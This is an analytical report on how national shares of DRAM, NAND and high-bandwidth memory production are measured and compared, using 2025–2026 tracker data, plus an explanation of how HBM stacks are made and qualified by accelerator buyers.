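# National Shares of DRAM, NAND and High-Bandwidth Memory Production

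## Memory chips, their makers and four ways to measure a country's share

Memory chips hold the data that a computer, phone or server is using or storing. Two kinds dominate the market. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the fast working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND flash keeps data without power, so solid-state drives and phones use it for storage. A few companies from South Korea, the United States, Japan, China and Taiwan make almost all of both.

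High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a form of DRAM made of several stacked dies (a die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer). The stack sits right beside a processor, which can then read from it much faster. Conventional DRAM is all other DRAM, such as the DDR5 in servers and PCs or the LPDDR5 in phones.

A country's share of this industry can differ within the same quarter depending on whether one counts money, bits, wafers or exports.

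### Why an AI accelerator needs HBM beside it

Two Google engineers, Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, give ballpark figures for the main kinds of memory:

| Device | Capacity | Bandwidth | Read latency | Write endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 10–100 ns | high |
| One DDR5 module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 10–100 ns | high |
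| One flash card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s (reading) | tens of thousands of ns | low |

The HBM stack holds somewhat less than the DDR5 module but delivers data about 32 times as fast. Flash holds far more than either, but it is slow and wears out with repeated writing.

Memory bandwidth limits how fast a language model generates text, because the model produces one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and the chip has to read the model's weights out of memory for each token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes this limit with the "roofline" formula, in which the speed a chip can reach is either its peak arithmetic rate or the product of its memory bandwidth and the number of operations it performs per byte read, whichever is smaller. Text generation performs few operations per byte, so the second term is smaller and extra arithmetic units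 sit idle.

Patel and Singh put the weights of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 140 GB. Eight HBM4 stacks together supply about 13,100 GB/s, enough to read those weights about 94 times a second, so a single user could get at most about 94 tokens a second. Eight DDR5 modules supply 408 GB/s, which limits the same user to fewer than three. Serving many users at once spreads each reading of the weights over more tokens, but the chip must still re-read each user's own cache of earlier tokens at every step.

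Much of HBM's bandwidth advantage comes from its position. A stack right next to the processor can use many more parallel connections than ordinary DRAM, which sits on separate chips and reaches the processor over the motherboard through fairly narrow channels, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). Even so, memory bandwidth is falling further behind computing performance. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Micron engineer Raghu Sriramaneni estimated that the computing performance of accelerators roughly triples every two years while HBM bandwidth less than doubles, according to TrendForce's *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens* (2026).

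### The makers and their home countries

| Company | Home country | Main memory products |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | South Korea | DRAM including HBM, NAND |
| SK Hynix | South Korea | DRAM including HBM, NAND |
| Micron | United States | DRAM including HBM, NAND |
| SanDisk | United States | NAND |
| Kioxia | Japan | NAND |
| CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) | China | DRAM |
| YMTC (Yangtze Memory Technologies) | China | NAND |
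| Nanya | Taiwan | DRAM |
| Winbond | Taiwan | DRAM, mostly on older processes |

Smaller DRAM makers include PSMC in Taiwan and JHICC in China. With so few companies, a "national" share is usually the share of one or two firms, and a single firm's good quarter can look like a national trend.

SemiAnalysis' *Memory Model*, a commercial dataset on the industry, counts the NAND maker Solidigm as part of SK Hynix, treats Kioxia and SanDisk as one vendor, and tracks YMTC under DRAM as well as NAND. An analyst who wants separate Japanese and American NAND shares has to split the Kioxia and SanDisk entry.

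### Revenue share

A country's revenue share is the share of world sales revenue that goes to its makers. It is the easiest of the four measures to estimate because listed companies publish their sales. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, builds its quarterly DRAM revenue series from the makers' financial statements and its own data sources. Counterpoint Research publishes a rival series.

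An estimator still has to use some judgement. Micron's fiscal quarters, for instance, do not match calendar quarters, so they have to be adjusted before Micron is compared with Samsung. The published tables also differ in which makers they name. TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) names Korean, American and Taiwanese makers but no Chinese one, so a reader cannot work out China's share from it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) lists CXMT, but its column is headed only "market share", and the tracker behind it covers both bits and revenue. It also rounds to whole percentages. This hardly matters for Samsung, but a maker at "1%" could have anything from 0.5% to nearly 1.5%, a threefold range.

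The larger blind spot is price. Revenue share cannot distinguish a country that makes more chips from one whose chips have become dearer.

### Bit share

Bit share counts the storage capacity that makers ship, regardless of price. It comes closer to physical output, but companies disclose much less about it. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) gives DRAM revenue in dollars but describes bit shipments only as "up slightly" from the previous quarter. To estimate total shipments, an analyst has to apply such changes to an older estimate, and any error in that estimate carries into every later quarter.

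Research firms track the memory market from both the supply side and the demand side. On the supply side, DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's memory division, surveys makers about their output by product and density, then combines the answers with data on wafer starts, dies per wafer, yields (the fraction of chips that work) and inventories. On the demand side, Omdia's *DRAM Market Tracker* uses forecasts for each type of device and the growing amount of DRAM in each. Counterpoint Research's *Memory DRAM Tracker and Forecast Q2 2026* covers production as well as bit shipments by brand, application and type. Production and shipments can differ in a given quarter because makers may build up inventory and sell it later.

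Most of this data requires a subscription, so outsiders can rarely check a bit share as they can a revenue share, which they can compare with a company's accounts. Bit share also gives a gigabit of HBM4 the same weight as a gigabit of an old memory type in a television, so a country could ship a large part of the world's bits without being able to supply memory for any AI accelerator.

### Wafer capacity

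Wafer capacity is the number of silicon wafers a factory can start processing each month. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, defines it as a maximum that does not depend on chip type, die size or yield. Its database draws on commercial sources, including World Fab Watch, a quarterly list of the world's chip factories from the industry association SEMI, and 300mm Watch from the analysis firm TechInsights.

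The OECD counts wafers in 8-inch equivalents, while DRAMeXchange reports DRAM wafer starts in 12-inch wafers. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so a factory that starts 100,000 of the larger wafers a month appears as 225,000 on the OECD's scale. Reading the OECD's figure as a count of 12-inch wafers would therefore more than double a country's apparent output.

Capacity shows what a country could make and where, and factories are hard to hide. It does not show how much of that capacity is in use, so SemiAnalysis tracks utilisation separately. A country's total capacity for all chips is also a poor guide to its memory capacity. The OECD found that one plant can substitute for another only to a limited extent, so a country with many factories for power chips or processors cannot simply switch them to DRAM.

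### Exports

Customs offices record the value and quantity of chips that leave a country. Their figures are free, come out monthly and don't depend on market-research firms' estimates. The categories are the weak point, because the international customs code 8542.32 covers "Memories" of every kind and each country decides how to divide it further. The Japan Tariff Association lists a separate line for DRAM dies without a casing, but Japanese customs counts these in pieces, which can hold very different amounts of data.

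Export weight is no better as a measure. TrendForce's *South Korea Chip Export Volume Falls Yet Revenue Surges* (2026), citing Korean trade-association data, reports that South Korea's chip exports fell in tons early in 2026 while their value rose steeply. The headline Korean figure also covers all semiconductors, a sizeable minority of which are not memory, according to AMRO (2026), a research office that monitors Asian economies.

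HBM is even harder to find in the data because Korean trade figures include it among "multi-chip packages". KED Global's *SK Hynix’s HBM exports plummet, now susceptible to seasonal demand* (2025) uses this category as a stand-in for HBM sales. Chiang and Strom, writing for the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, cite a better version from the data firm Aicel, which took the provisional export values for Icheon and Cheongju, the two cities with SK Hynix's main plants. It is a reasonable proxy, though it also counts any other multi-chip packages exported from those cities.

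Trade data omits chips used in the country where they were made, such as those a Chinese phone maker buys from a Chinese memory factory. It can also count the same die twice, when one country exports it bare and a second country packages it and exports it again.

### Ownership and location

Each of these measures also requires a rule for assigning a factory to a country. Share by ownership counts a factory's output toward the country where the company has its headquarters, while share by location counts it toward the country where the factory stands. For example, the DRAM wafers Micron makes in Hiroshima count as American by ownership and Japanese by location.

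Revenue and bit rankings list companies, so adding them up by country gives shares by ownership. Export figures give shares by location. Wafer capacity can be counted either by ownership or by location. The trade outlet Evertiq has reported the same world total by headquarters and by site, and DRAMeXchange sells breakdowns by brand, factory and region. Many disagreements about "Korea's share" or "China's share" probably arise because one person counts by ownership and another by location.

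Ownership suits questions about who earns the profits and decides where to invest, while location suits questions about the damage an earthquake or a blockade could do. Location can still be ambiguous. Micron is preparing to package HBM in Singapore, so a stack could contain dies made in one country and be packaged in another. The OECD's capacity data covers only the factories that process wafers, so such a stack would count entirely toward the country where the dies were made.

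### How price turns bit share into revenue share

An exact equation links the first two measures. A maker that ships *b* bits at an average price *p* earns *b* × *p*. The whole industry ships *B* bits at an average price *P* and earns *B* × *P*. Dividing one by the other gives:

**revenue share = bit share × (the maker's price per bit ÷ the average price per bit)**

The average must cover all bits sold, including the maker's own. A country's figure combines the bits and revenue of its makers.

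A country's share of DRAM revenue can rise even when its output doesn't change. Suppose two invented countries, Northland and Southland, have one DRAM maker each. In spring both ship 100 million gigabits at $1 a gigabit, so each has half the bits and half the revenue. In summer both ship the same quantity again. Northland's customers are data centres, which bid against each other and push its price up to $3. Southland's maker has fixed contracts with phone companies and still gets $1. Northland now earns $300 million and Southland $100 million. The average price is $2, so Northland's revenue share is 50% × (3 ÷ 2) = 75%, up 25 points from spring.

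Suppose that in autumn Southland doubles its output to 200 million gigabits, with both prices unchanged. Southland then ships two-thirds of the world's bits and collects 40% of the revenue, so a writer could truthfully call either country the leader, depending on whether they count bits or revenue.

According to TrendForce, Samsung gained revenue share in the last quarter of 2025 because its average price rose steeply, while its bit shipments grew only a little, much as in the Northland summer.

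The equation is an accounting identity and does not explain why prices differ. A country's price per bit can rise because customers pay more for the same product or because its makers have moved to a more expensive one. The equation also does not provide an independent check on the data, because analysts often calculate price by dividing revenue by bits, as S&P Global (2026) does. The two sides then agree automatically, even if the bit estimate is wrong.

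### Why wafers convert poorly into bits

Getting from wafers to bits takes several more numbers:

**bits = wafers started × dies per wafer × yield × bits per die**

The process generation determines how small a maker can make its memory cells. TechInsights' *Industry-leading DDR5 Technology*, an older teardown, measured comparable DDR5 dies at 66.26 m² for Micron, which was using a newer process, 73.58 mm² for Samsung and 75.21 mm² for SK Hynix. A Micron wafer therefore held about 13% more dies than an SK Hynix wafer, before any difference in yield. The ranking may well have changed since, but such gaps are why Yole Group's *Market Monitor* tracks each supplier's bits per wafer relative to the leader. In NAND, the number of layers also matters, and SemiAnalysis follows products from 176 layers to more than 300.

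Yield can matter more than die size. If two factories start the same number of wafers with the same design, but 90% of the dies work in one and 60% in the other, the first produces 50% more bits. Makers guard their yields closely, and outside estimates for a new factory or process are partly guesswork.

HBM distorts the conversion most. Vertical connections and extra wiring take up area on its dies, and losses in stacking mean that more wafers are needed. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, put the "trade ratio" between HBM and DDR5 at 3 to 1 in December 2025 and expected it to rise with each generation. Otto (2026), in *Micron*, reports that Manish Bhatia, who runs the company's operations, said in May 2026 that HBM needs more than three times the wafer capacity per bit. Both figures come from Micron, which has an interest in explaining to customers why supply is short. Its rivals'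 ratios may differ, but a threefold gap is too large to leave out of the conversion.

HBM and conventional DRAM come off the same production lines, so a maker can shift between them without building anything. Suppose a maker uses all 100 of its wafers for DDR5, then moves 30 to HBM. If HBM takes three times as many wafers per bit, those 30 wafers yield only as many bits as 10 did before. The maker's wafer capacity is unchanged, but its bit output falls by a fifth, from 100 units to 80. If HBM sells for five times as much per bit as DDR5, the maker's revenue rises by a fifth.

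## Who makes DRAM and NAND: sales, shipments and factory locations

South Korean companies took about two-thirds of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and estimates from the two main trackers, TrendForce and Counterpoint, differ only slightly. TrendForce's figures below come from Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), and Counterpoint's come from Korean reporter 박's *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (2026). All shares are by company ownership.

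| Country | Makers | TrendForce, Q3 2026 | Change since Q3 2025 | Counterpoint, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Samsung 37.8%, SK Hynix 28.7% | 66.5% | +0.7 points | 67% |
| United States | Micron | 20.6% | −5.1 points | 21% |
| China | CXMT | about 9.2% | about +3.5 points | 9% |
| Taiwan | Nanya 2.2%, Winbond 0.8%, PSMC 0.1% | 3.0% | +0.9 points | about 3%, including all others |

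The Chinese figure in the TrendForce column is CXMT's own revenue divided by TrendForce's world total of $192.6 billion. CXMT reported 118.7 billion yuan for the quarter, or $17.8 billion at about 6.68 yuan to the dollar. IT之家's *TrendForce数据：五大上市NAND闪存制造商2026Q3相关营收环比增长25.2%* (2026) used that rate, which is from 2 December. CXMT's revenue is 9.2% of TrendForce's total and 8.9% of Counterpoint's, which is close to $200 billion. The average rate for the quarter would be more accurate, but a difference of a few per cent in the exchange rate changes the share by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

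A second check gives nearly the same answer. The Korean, American and Taiwanese makers in TrendForce's ranking had combined sales of $173.8 billion, which leaves $18.8 billion for everyone else. Subtracting CXMT's $17.8 billion leaves about $1 billion for the very small makers, which had sales of $0.8 billion the quarter before.

CXMT's revenue was 613% higher than a year earlier, which implies revenue of about 16.6 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025. That was roughly $2.3 billion at the exchange rate then, or 5.7% of the market. Based on the company's accounts, its market share has since grown by about 60%, although Counterpoint's rounded figures of 5% then and 9% now suggest that it nearly doubled.

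### The starting quarter matters

Counterpoint Research publishes a longer series, which adds up by country as follows. The last column comes from 박's report.

| Country | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 72% | 66% | 68% | 67% | 63% | 67% |
| United States | 22% | 26% | 22% | 22% | 24% | 21% |
| China (CXMT) | 4% | 5% | 8% | 8% | 10% | 9% |

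Since the second quarter of 2025, South Korea's share has fallen five percentage points and the United States' share has fallen one. Since the third quarter, South Korea's share has risen slightly and the United States' share has fallen five points. Micron had an unusually good third quarter in 2025, so the American loss in the first table is mostly a return to normal. China's share has grown over both periods.

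South Korea's dip to 63% in the second quarter of 2026 came entirely from SK Hynix. In TrendForce's series, which Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* reproduces, SK Hynix's share fell from 28.8% to 24.9% even though its revenue rose 38%. HBM made up a larger proportion of its bit shipments than of its two big rivals', which held back its average price while server DRAM prices rose sharply. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* also cites SK Hynix's long-term contracts as a factor. In the third quarter, the company's revenue rose 43% and its share recovered to 28.7%.

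### How accurate the trackers are

Early estimates of CXMT's market share have been inaccurate. *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in Q2 2026* (Choi, Hwang and Shah, 2026) presented Counterpoint's first estimate for the second quarter on 4 August. TweakTown's *Samsung leads the DRAM market in 2026 as China's CXMT gains ground* lists the estimated shares as 39% for Samsung, 26% for SK Hynix, 25% for Micron and 7% for CXMT. By 4 September the figure for CXMT was 10%, according to TechNode's *ChangXin Memory reaches 10% of global DRAM market in Q2* (2026). TrendForce's estimate is 9.5%.

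Between the two estimates, CXMT released its first half-year accounts as a listed company, which TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026) covered on 31 August. These accounts very probably prompted the revision. Raising CXMT from 7% to 10% enlarges the world total by about 3%, which would lower Samsung to 37.7%, SK Hynix to 25.2% and Micron to 24.2%. Counterpoint's revised figures are 38%, 25% and 24%, so a correction to CXMT alone is enough to explain every change in the table.

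TrendForce's revenue figures for CXMT closely match the company's accounts. 中财网's *长鑫科技跻身全球第四 DRAM供不应求+HBM放量双驱动* (2026), an investor news item, reports revenue of 269 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026. Subtracting the third quarter leaves 150.3 billion yuan for the first half. TrendForce gives $7.3 billion for the first quarter and $14.6 billion for the second. The two sources agree at an average exchange rate of 6.84 yuan to the dollar, which is 2% away from the December rate.

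Estimates for late 2025 are less certain because CXMT was not yet publicly traded. Counterpoint gives it an 8% share for the fourth quarter. TrendForce's ranking for that quarter, in Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026), does not list CXMT separately and gives all "others" a combined share of only 7.1%. Even allowing for rounding, the two figures cannot both be right. The estimate for the third quarter of 2026 is more reliable because Counterpoint published its shares in early November, after CXMT published its results on 30 October.

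The older makers publish full accounts, but trackers disagreed about which of them was the largest DRAM maker in the third quarter of 2025. Omdia ranked SK hynix first, according to the Korea Times' *SK hynix maintains lead in global DRAM market in Q3* (2025). China Flash Market (CFM), a Chinese research firm, ranked Samsung first, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Reclaims Top Spot in Global DRAM Market with 34.8% Share*.

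| Tracker | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron | World DRAM revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | 33.2% ($13.75bn) | 32.6% ($13.5bn) | 25.7% ($10.65bn) | $41.4bn |
| Omdia | 34.1% | 33.7% | 25.8% | $40.3bn |
| CFM | 34.4% ($13.79bn) | 34.8% ($13.94bn) | 22.4% ($8.98bn) | $40.0bn |

CFM's and TrendForce's figures for SK Hynix are within $40 million of each other. Their figures for Samsung differ by about 3%, which was enough to reverse the order of the two Korean firms, since they were less than 2% apart on either count.

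The gap on Micron is much larger, at $1.67 billion, probably because CFM used Micron's fiscal quarter without adjusting it. That quarter runs from June to August, a month earlier than the calendar quarter. TrendForce puts Micron's DRAM revenue growth at 53% for the quarter, or about 15% a month. Moving the quarter back one month would therefore lower TrendForce's $10.65 billion to about $9.2 billion, close to CFM's figure.

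Micron's fiscal quarter affects the national shares, but not which of the other two companies ranks first. South Korea's share is 69.2% in CFM's figures and 65.8% in TrendForce's. Replacing CFM's figure for Micron with TrendForce's lowers CFM's Korean share to 66.5%, which removes most of the difference.

### How much of CXMT's rise is price

Most of CXMT's sevenfold revenue growth must have come from higher prices. Industry revenue rose 369% over the year, according to Counterpoint, while bit shipments grew only about 4% in the third quarter of 2026. The average price reached $1.90 a gigabit. CXMT's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 89.5%, which would be hard to reach by undercutting competitors.

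However, higher prices could lift CXMT's share only if prices for its products rose more than average, and they did. Over the year, HBM revenue nearly doubled, while DDR revenue rose 500% and LPDDR revenue rose nearly 400%, according to Counterpoint figures in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). CXMT sells DDR and LPDDR, and no Chinese maker yet produces HBM in volume, according to *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026).

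At these growth rates, a maker that had 5.7% of the market in the third quarter of 2025, sold only DDR and kept pace with other DDR makers would have increased its revenue sixfold. The market grew 4.7-fold, so the maker's share would have reached 7.3%. If it had sold only LPDDR, its share would have reached about 6.1%. CXMT makes both, so product mix alone explains roughly 0.4 to 1.6 points of its 3.5-point gain.

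The other two or three points came from CXMT growing faster than other makers of conventional DRAM. Some of that growth was in volume, as CXMT credits higher sales volumes along with higher prices and lower costs. Some may be a second price effect, because server memory prices have risen fastest and CXMT's server revenue overtook its mobile revenue for the first time in the second quarter, according to TrendForce. Revenue figures alone can't separate the effects of volume and price.

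In the third quarter, the price effect no longer raised CXMT's share. Its revenue grew about 22% from the second quarter, slightly less than the market's 24.5%, so its share slipped even though it sold more than ever. TrendForce, as reported by Evertiq, forecasts that contract prices in the fourth quarter will rise 10–15% for conventional DRAM and 15–20% for all DRAM, including HBM. HBM must therefore be raising the overall figure. Counterpoint also expects CXMT's share to come under pressure as its rivals ship more HBM4, which is more expensive. A fall in China's share of revenue over the next few quarters would therefore not be good evidence that Chinese output is falling.

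### NAND: China is third in bits and lower in revenue

The difference between revenue share and bit share is easier to see in NAND, because Counterpoint publishes both for the same quarter. The shares below are from *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026). The last column is revenue share divided by bit share.

| Maker | Country | Revenue share | Bit share | Price per bit (average = 1) |
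|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | South Korea | 28% | 24% | 1.17 |
| SK Hynix | South Korea | 19% | 21% | 0.90 |
| YMTC | China | 13% | 16% | 0.81 |
| Kioxia, Micron, SanDisk and others | Japan, United States | 40% | 39% | 1.03 |

YMTC earned about 30% less per bit than Samsung, though because of rounding the gap could be anywhere from 22% to 37%. Choi attributes it to YMTC's lower prices and its low sales of server products. YMTC may therefore charge as much as Samsung for the same type of product. SK Hynix has been moving towards enterprise drives, which fetch high prices, but still earns less than average per bit. One possible reason is that its subsidiary Solidigm specialises in very large drives, which tend to be cheaper per bit than fast ones.

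TrendForce's revenue figures are more detailed for the makers in the last row. 박 (2026), in *D램 이어 낸드도 AI 특수…내년 생산량 절반 선점*, reports $15.0 billion for Kioxia (15% of the world total), $14.5 billion for Micron (14%) and $11.0 billion for SanDisk (11%). None of the three shipped more bits than YMTC, which has been third for two quarters in a row.

South Korea has 47% of NAND revenue by Counterpoint's count and about 45.5% by TrendForce's. The United States has about 25%, Japan 15% and China 13%. Measured in bits, South Korea has 45% and China 16%.

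TrendForce's ranking covers five publicly traded companies with combined revenue of $86.3 billion and leaves out YMTC, which is not publicly traded. Samsung's $28.0 billion is 32% of that sum, but TrendForce gives Samsung 27.9%, so its percentages must refer to a world total of about $100 billion. That leaves about $14 billion for all other companies, which fits Counterpoint's 13% for YMTC. Outsiders can't yet check YMTC's share against company accounts, as they can with CXMT, though YMTC is preparing to go public, according to headlines in 每日经济新闻's *机构：长江存储NAND闪存比特出货量位居第三* (2026).

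Micron's fiscal calendar also affects the NAND comparison. Choi's figures for Micron cover June to August, when its price rose about 30% and its bit shipments about 10%, a pace that adds more than a tenth to revenue each month. Evertiq's *Top five NAND Flash brands post 77% revenue surge in Q2* (2026) reports that Micron climbed to third place in TrendForce's revenue ranking in the second quarter. Kioxia retook third place in the third quarter with a lead of roughly 3%. If TrendForce also counts Micron's fiscal quarter, that lead could be due to the difference in reporting dates.

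Higher physical output explains more of China's rise in NAND than of its rise in DRAM revenue. YMTC's share of bits shipped rose from a little over 12% last year to 16% this year, while world shipments grew 14%, so YMTC shipped about 50% more bits than last year. Samsung's share of bits fell from 25% in the second quarter (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung remains No. 1 in NAND market despite falling market share*) to 24% in the third.

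Revenue share has shifted in the same direction as the bit figures. In CFM's figures for the third quarter of 2025, the two Korean makers had 48%, Kioxia 16.5%, the two American makers 25% and all other makers 10.5%. In TrendForce's figures for the third quarter of 2026, the other makers had about 14%. A point of the difference could come from the two trackers using different methods.

### Counting factories where they stand

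All the shares so far are by ownership. Counting by location changes the picture a good deal.

| Location | Main memory plants | Effect on the country's share |
|---|---|---|
| China | CXMT and YMTC; Samsung in Xi'an (NAND); SK Hynix in Wuxi (DRAM) and Dalian (NAND) | Rises in both |
| South Korea | Samsung and SK Hynix | Falls in both |
| Japan | Kioxia-SanDisk joint plants (NAND); Micron in Hiroshima (DRAM) | Rises in both |
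| Taiwan | Nanya, Winbond and PSMC; Micron (DRAM) | Rises in DRAM |
| Singapore | Micron (NAND) | Rises from nothing in NAND |
| United States | Micron (some DRAM) | Falls in DRAM, close to zero in NAND |

If NAND revenue is counted by where the chips are made rather than where the company is based, the United States loses almost all of its quarter of the market. SanDisk's chips come from the plants it shares with Kioxia in Japan, and Micron's come from Singapore. Japan's share rises from 15% to about 26%, and Singapore, which has no memory company of its own, goes from zero to about 14%.

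The Korean plants in China are harder to count because Samsung and SK Hynix do not publish current output for each plant. Estimates reported in the press around 2023 put Xi'an at about 40% of Samsung's NAND output, Wuxi at about 40% of SK Hynix's DRAM and Dalian at about 20% of its NAND. These shares have surely changed since, partly because the US government controls what equipment the plants may receive, but they indicate the rough size of the effect.

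If they still held, nearly 14 points of the world's NAND bits would move from South Korea to China, giving each country about 30%. By ownership, South Korea has 45% and China has 16%. In DRAM, 40% of SK Hynix's share is 11.5 points, which would raise China from 9% to about 21% of revenue and lower South Korea from 66.5% to 55%. The 11.5 points overstate the shift in revenue because SK Hynix makes its HBM in South Korea, where that revenue should stay.

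The other large unknown is how much of Micron's DRAM is made in each country. Most of it comes from Taiwan and Japan, but Micron does not split its revenue by factory. Each 10% of Micron's DRAM made in Taiwan adds two percentage points to Taiwan's 3% share, so Taiwan could easily have a larger share of DRAM by location than China's 9% by ownership.

### CXMT's wafers and the next plants

CXMT's revenue also gives a rough estimate of how many wafers it processes. At the world average price of $1.90 a gigabit, revenue of $17.8 billion corresponds to sales of about 9.4 billion gigabits. A 12-inch wafer has room for about 850 dies of 75 mm², the size of SK Hynix's DDR5 die in the older TechInsights teardown. With 16 gigabits per die and an assumed yield of 80%, each wafer produces about 10,900 gigabits. CXMT would need about 860,000 wafers a quarter, or 290,000 a month.

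The inputs for CXMT's price, die size and yield are guesses. The estimate becomes 360,000 wafers a month if CXMT sells at 20% below the average price, and about 255,000 if its yield is 90%. It also covers the wafers CXMT turned into sales, not its capacity. YMTC's wafers are harder to estimate this way because the number of layers in its chips matters as much as their area.

New factories will not change the national shares much before 2028. 凤凰网 reports that Counterpoint expects most of the major ones to start production that year. Micron said in December 2025 that it expected the first wafers from a new plant in Idaho in mid-2027. Reaching full output takes longer, so the share of DRAM made in the United States would probably not rise noticeably until 2028.

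China is the most likely exception. Brokers cited by 中财网 expect the second phase of CXMT's Hefei plant and its Beijing plant to reach full output, though 中财网 gives no date and brokers' forecasts tend to be optimistic. In NAND, YMTC may gain share simply because other makers are limiting their expansion. 박 reports that the big makers are moving capacity to DRAM and HBM, and IT之家 cites TrendForce's view that they have little interest in expanding NAND. If YMTC keeps adding bits at this year's rate while the market grows 14%, it will pass 20% of world shipments by late 2027 and match SK Hynix.

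## High-bandwidth memory: how it is made and who supplies it

China's 9% of DRAM revenue includes hardly any HBM. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make 97% of HBM wafers, according to an estimate AI Frontiers published in February 2026. The same three companies had 87% of all DRAM revenue in the third quarter. Wafers and revenue are different measures, but HBM is clearly the more concentrated market, largely because a company that makes good DRAM must still master several more steps to make HBM.

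### From DRAM die to finished stack

An HBM maker starts by fabricating DRAM dies. Each memory cell stores its charge in a capacitor built in a deep, narrow hole. On the newest processes, the hole may be 60 times as deep as it is wide, according to *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025). The Korean makers call their two latest processes 1b and 1c. A newer process fits more bits into the same area and uses less power. A supplier with an older process can still make older HBM generations, but it will struggle to meet the speed and power requirements of the latest ones.

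The dies also need vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, to work as a stack. The maker etches holes 3–5 micrometres wide and less than 100 micrometres deep, fills them with metal and grinds down the back of the wafer to expose the metal. A badly etched or filled hole breaks a connection, and the thinned dies warp easily.

The base die sits at the bottom of the stack and carries signals between the DRAM dies and the processor. It sets the upper limit on the stack's bandwidth. Makers used to build base dies on DRAM processes, but HBM4's speeds favour the logic processes used for processors. Samsung has its own logic factories, while SK Hynix buys base dies from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Micron kept a DRAM process for its HBM4 base die and is moving to TSMC for HBM4E. In late 2025, Zakaria put Micron's HBM4 at up to 9 gigabits a second per connection and Samsung's and SK Hynix's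 at above 10. Micron said it had samples running at 11, but Zakaria doubted this.

An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, so the industry standard's minimum of 8 gigabits a second gives 2,048 GB/s. Samsung's 11.7 gigabits gives about 3,000 GB/s. (Ma and Patterson's ballpark of 1,638 GB/s corresponds to 6.4 gigabits.)

The maker then bonds the dies together by one of two methods:

- **Thermocompression bonding with non-conductive film**, which Samsung and Micron use, presses and heats the dies one at a time, with a film between them.
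- **Mass reflow with moulded underfill**, which SK Hynix uses, heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with an epoxy compound.

Zakaria considers SK Hynix's method faster and better at removing heat, which matters because HBM faults are the leading cause of AI chip failures. The method is prone to warping, which SK Hynix controls with an extra temporary bonding step. The epoxy is another obstacle for a newcomer. SK Hynix spent years developing its compound with the Japanese company Namics, which supplies it exclusively, so another maker would have to adapt a different material to its own process.

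Small losses at each layer compound as the stack grows. If one failed layer ruins a stack and each layer has a 99% chance of working, 89% of 12-layer stacks work. At 95% per layer, only 54% do, and most of the dies wasted in failed stacks are good. Makers test dies before stacking them, but those tests can't detect damage that bonding causes later.

Finally, a packaging company mounts the finished stacks and the processor side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with very fine wiring. TSMC does much of this work for Nvidia. A stack that fails at this stage can ruin a package containing an expensive processor and several other stacks.

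### How one approval can shift market share

Accelerator makers test a supplier's HBM for speed, heat and reliability before they order it in volume. Suppliers must repeat this process, called qualification, for each new generation of HBM. A few accelerator makers buy most HBM, so a single approval or delay can shift a large share of sales between suppliers within a quarter.

By October 2025, Samsung was supplying its HBM3E to Nvidia and other large customers after doubts about its quality tests, according to Financial News' *"Thank You, Memory" Samsung Electronics Achieves Highest-Ever Quarterly Revenue* (2025). Financial News' *[Conference Call] Samsung Electronics Completes Development of HBM4 and Ships Samples* (2025) reports that Samsung's HBM sales volume grew by roughly 85% in the third quarter of that year. Counterpoint Research estimates that Samsung's share of revenue rose from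 15% to 23%.

| Quarter | SK Hynix | Samsung | South Korea (both) | Micron (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 64% | 15% | 79% | 21% |
| Q3 2025 | 56% | 23% | 79% | 21% |
| Q4 2025 | 57% | 22% | 79% | 21% |
| Q1 2026 | 58% | 21% | 79% | 21% |
| Q2 2026 | 50% | 33% | 83% | 18% |

The three companies' shares in the last row add up to 101% because of rounding. Counterpoint's table ends with the second quarter of 2026, so the evidence for the third quarter is less direct.

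### Samsung's gains and SK Hynix's delay

Samsung took two risks with HBM4. It used 1c DRAM, while its rivals began with the 1b process they already used for HBM3E, and it made the base die on its own 4-nanometre logic process, according to *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). A new process usually starts with poor yields, so Samsung could have had a fast product it couldn't make in quantity. It began commercial shipments in February 2026.

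TrendForce said in June that SK Hynix, the leader in HBM3E, had trouble with the timing of HBM4's data signals, which delayed qualification (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). TrendForce said the delay pushed full volume production into the third quarter and led SK Hynix to move some capacity to DDR5 and LPDDR5. Nvidia also changed the production schedule of Rubin, the accelerator that uses HBM4. In October, SK Hynix said it was shipping 12-layer HBM4 on the schedule agreed with customers, which doesn't rule out an earlier delay.

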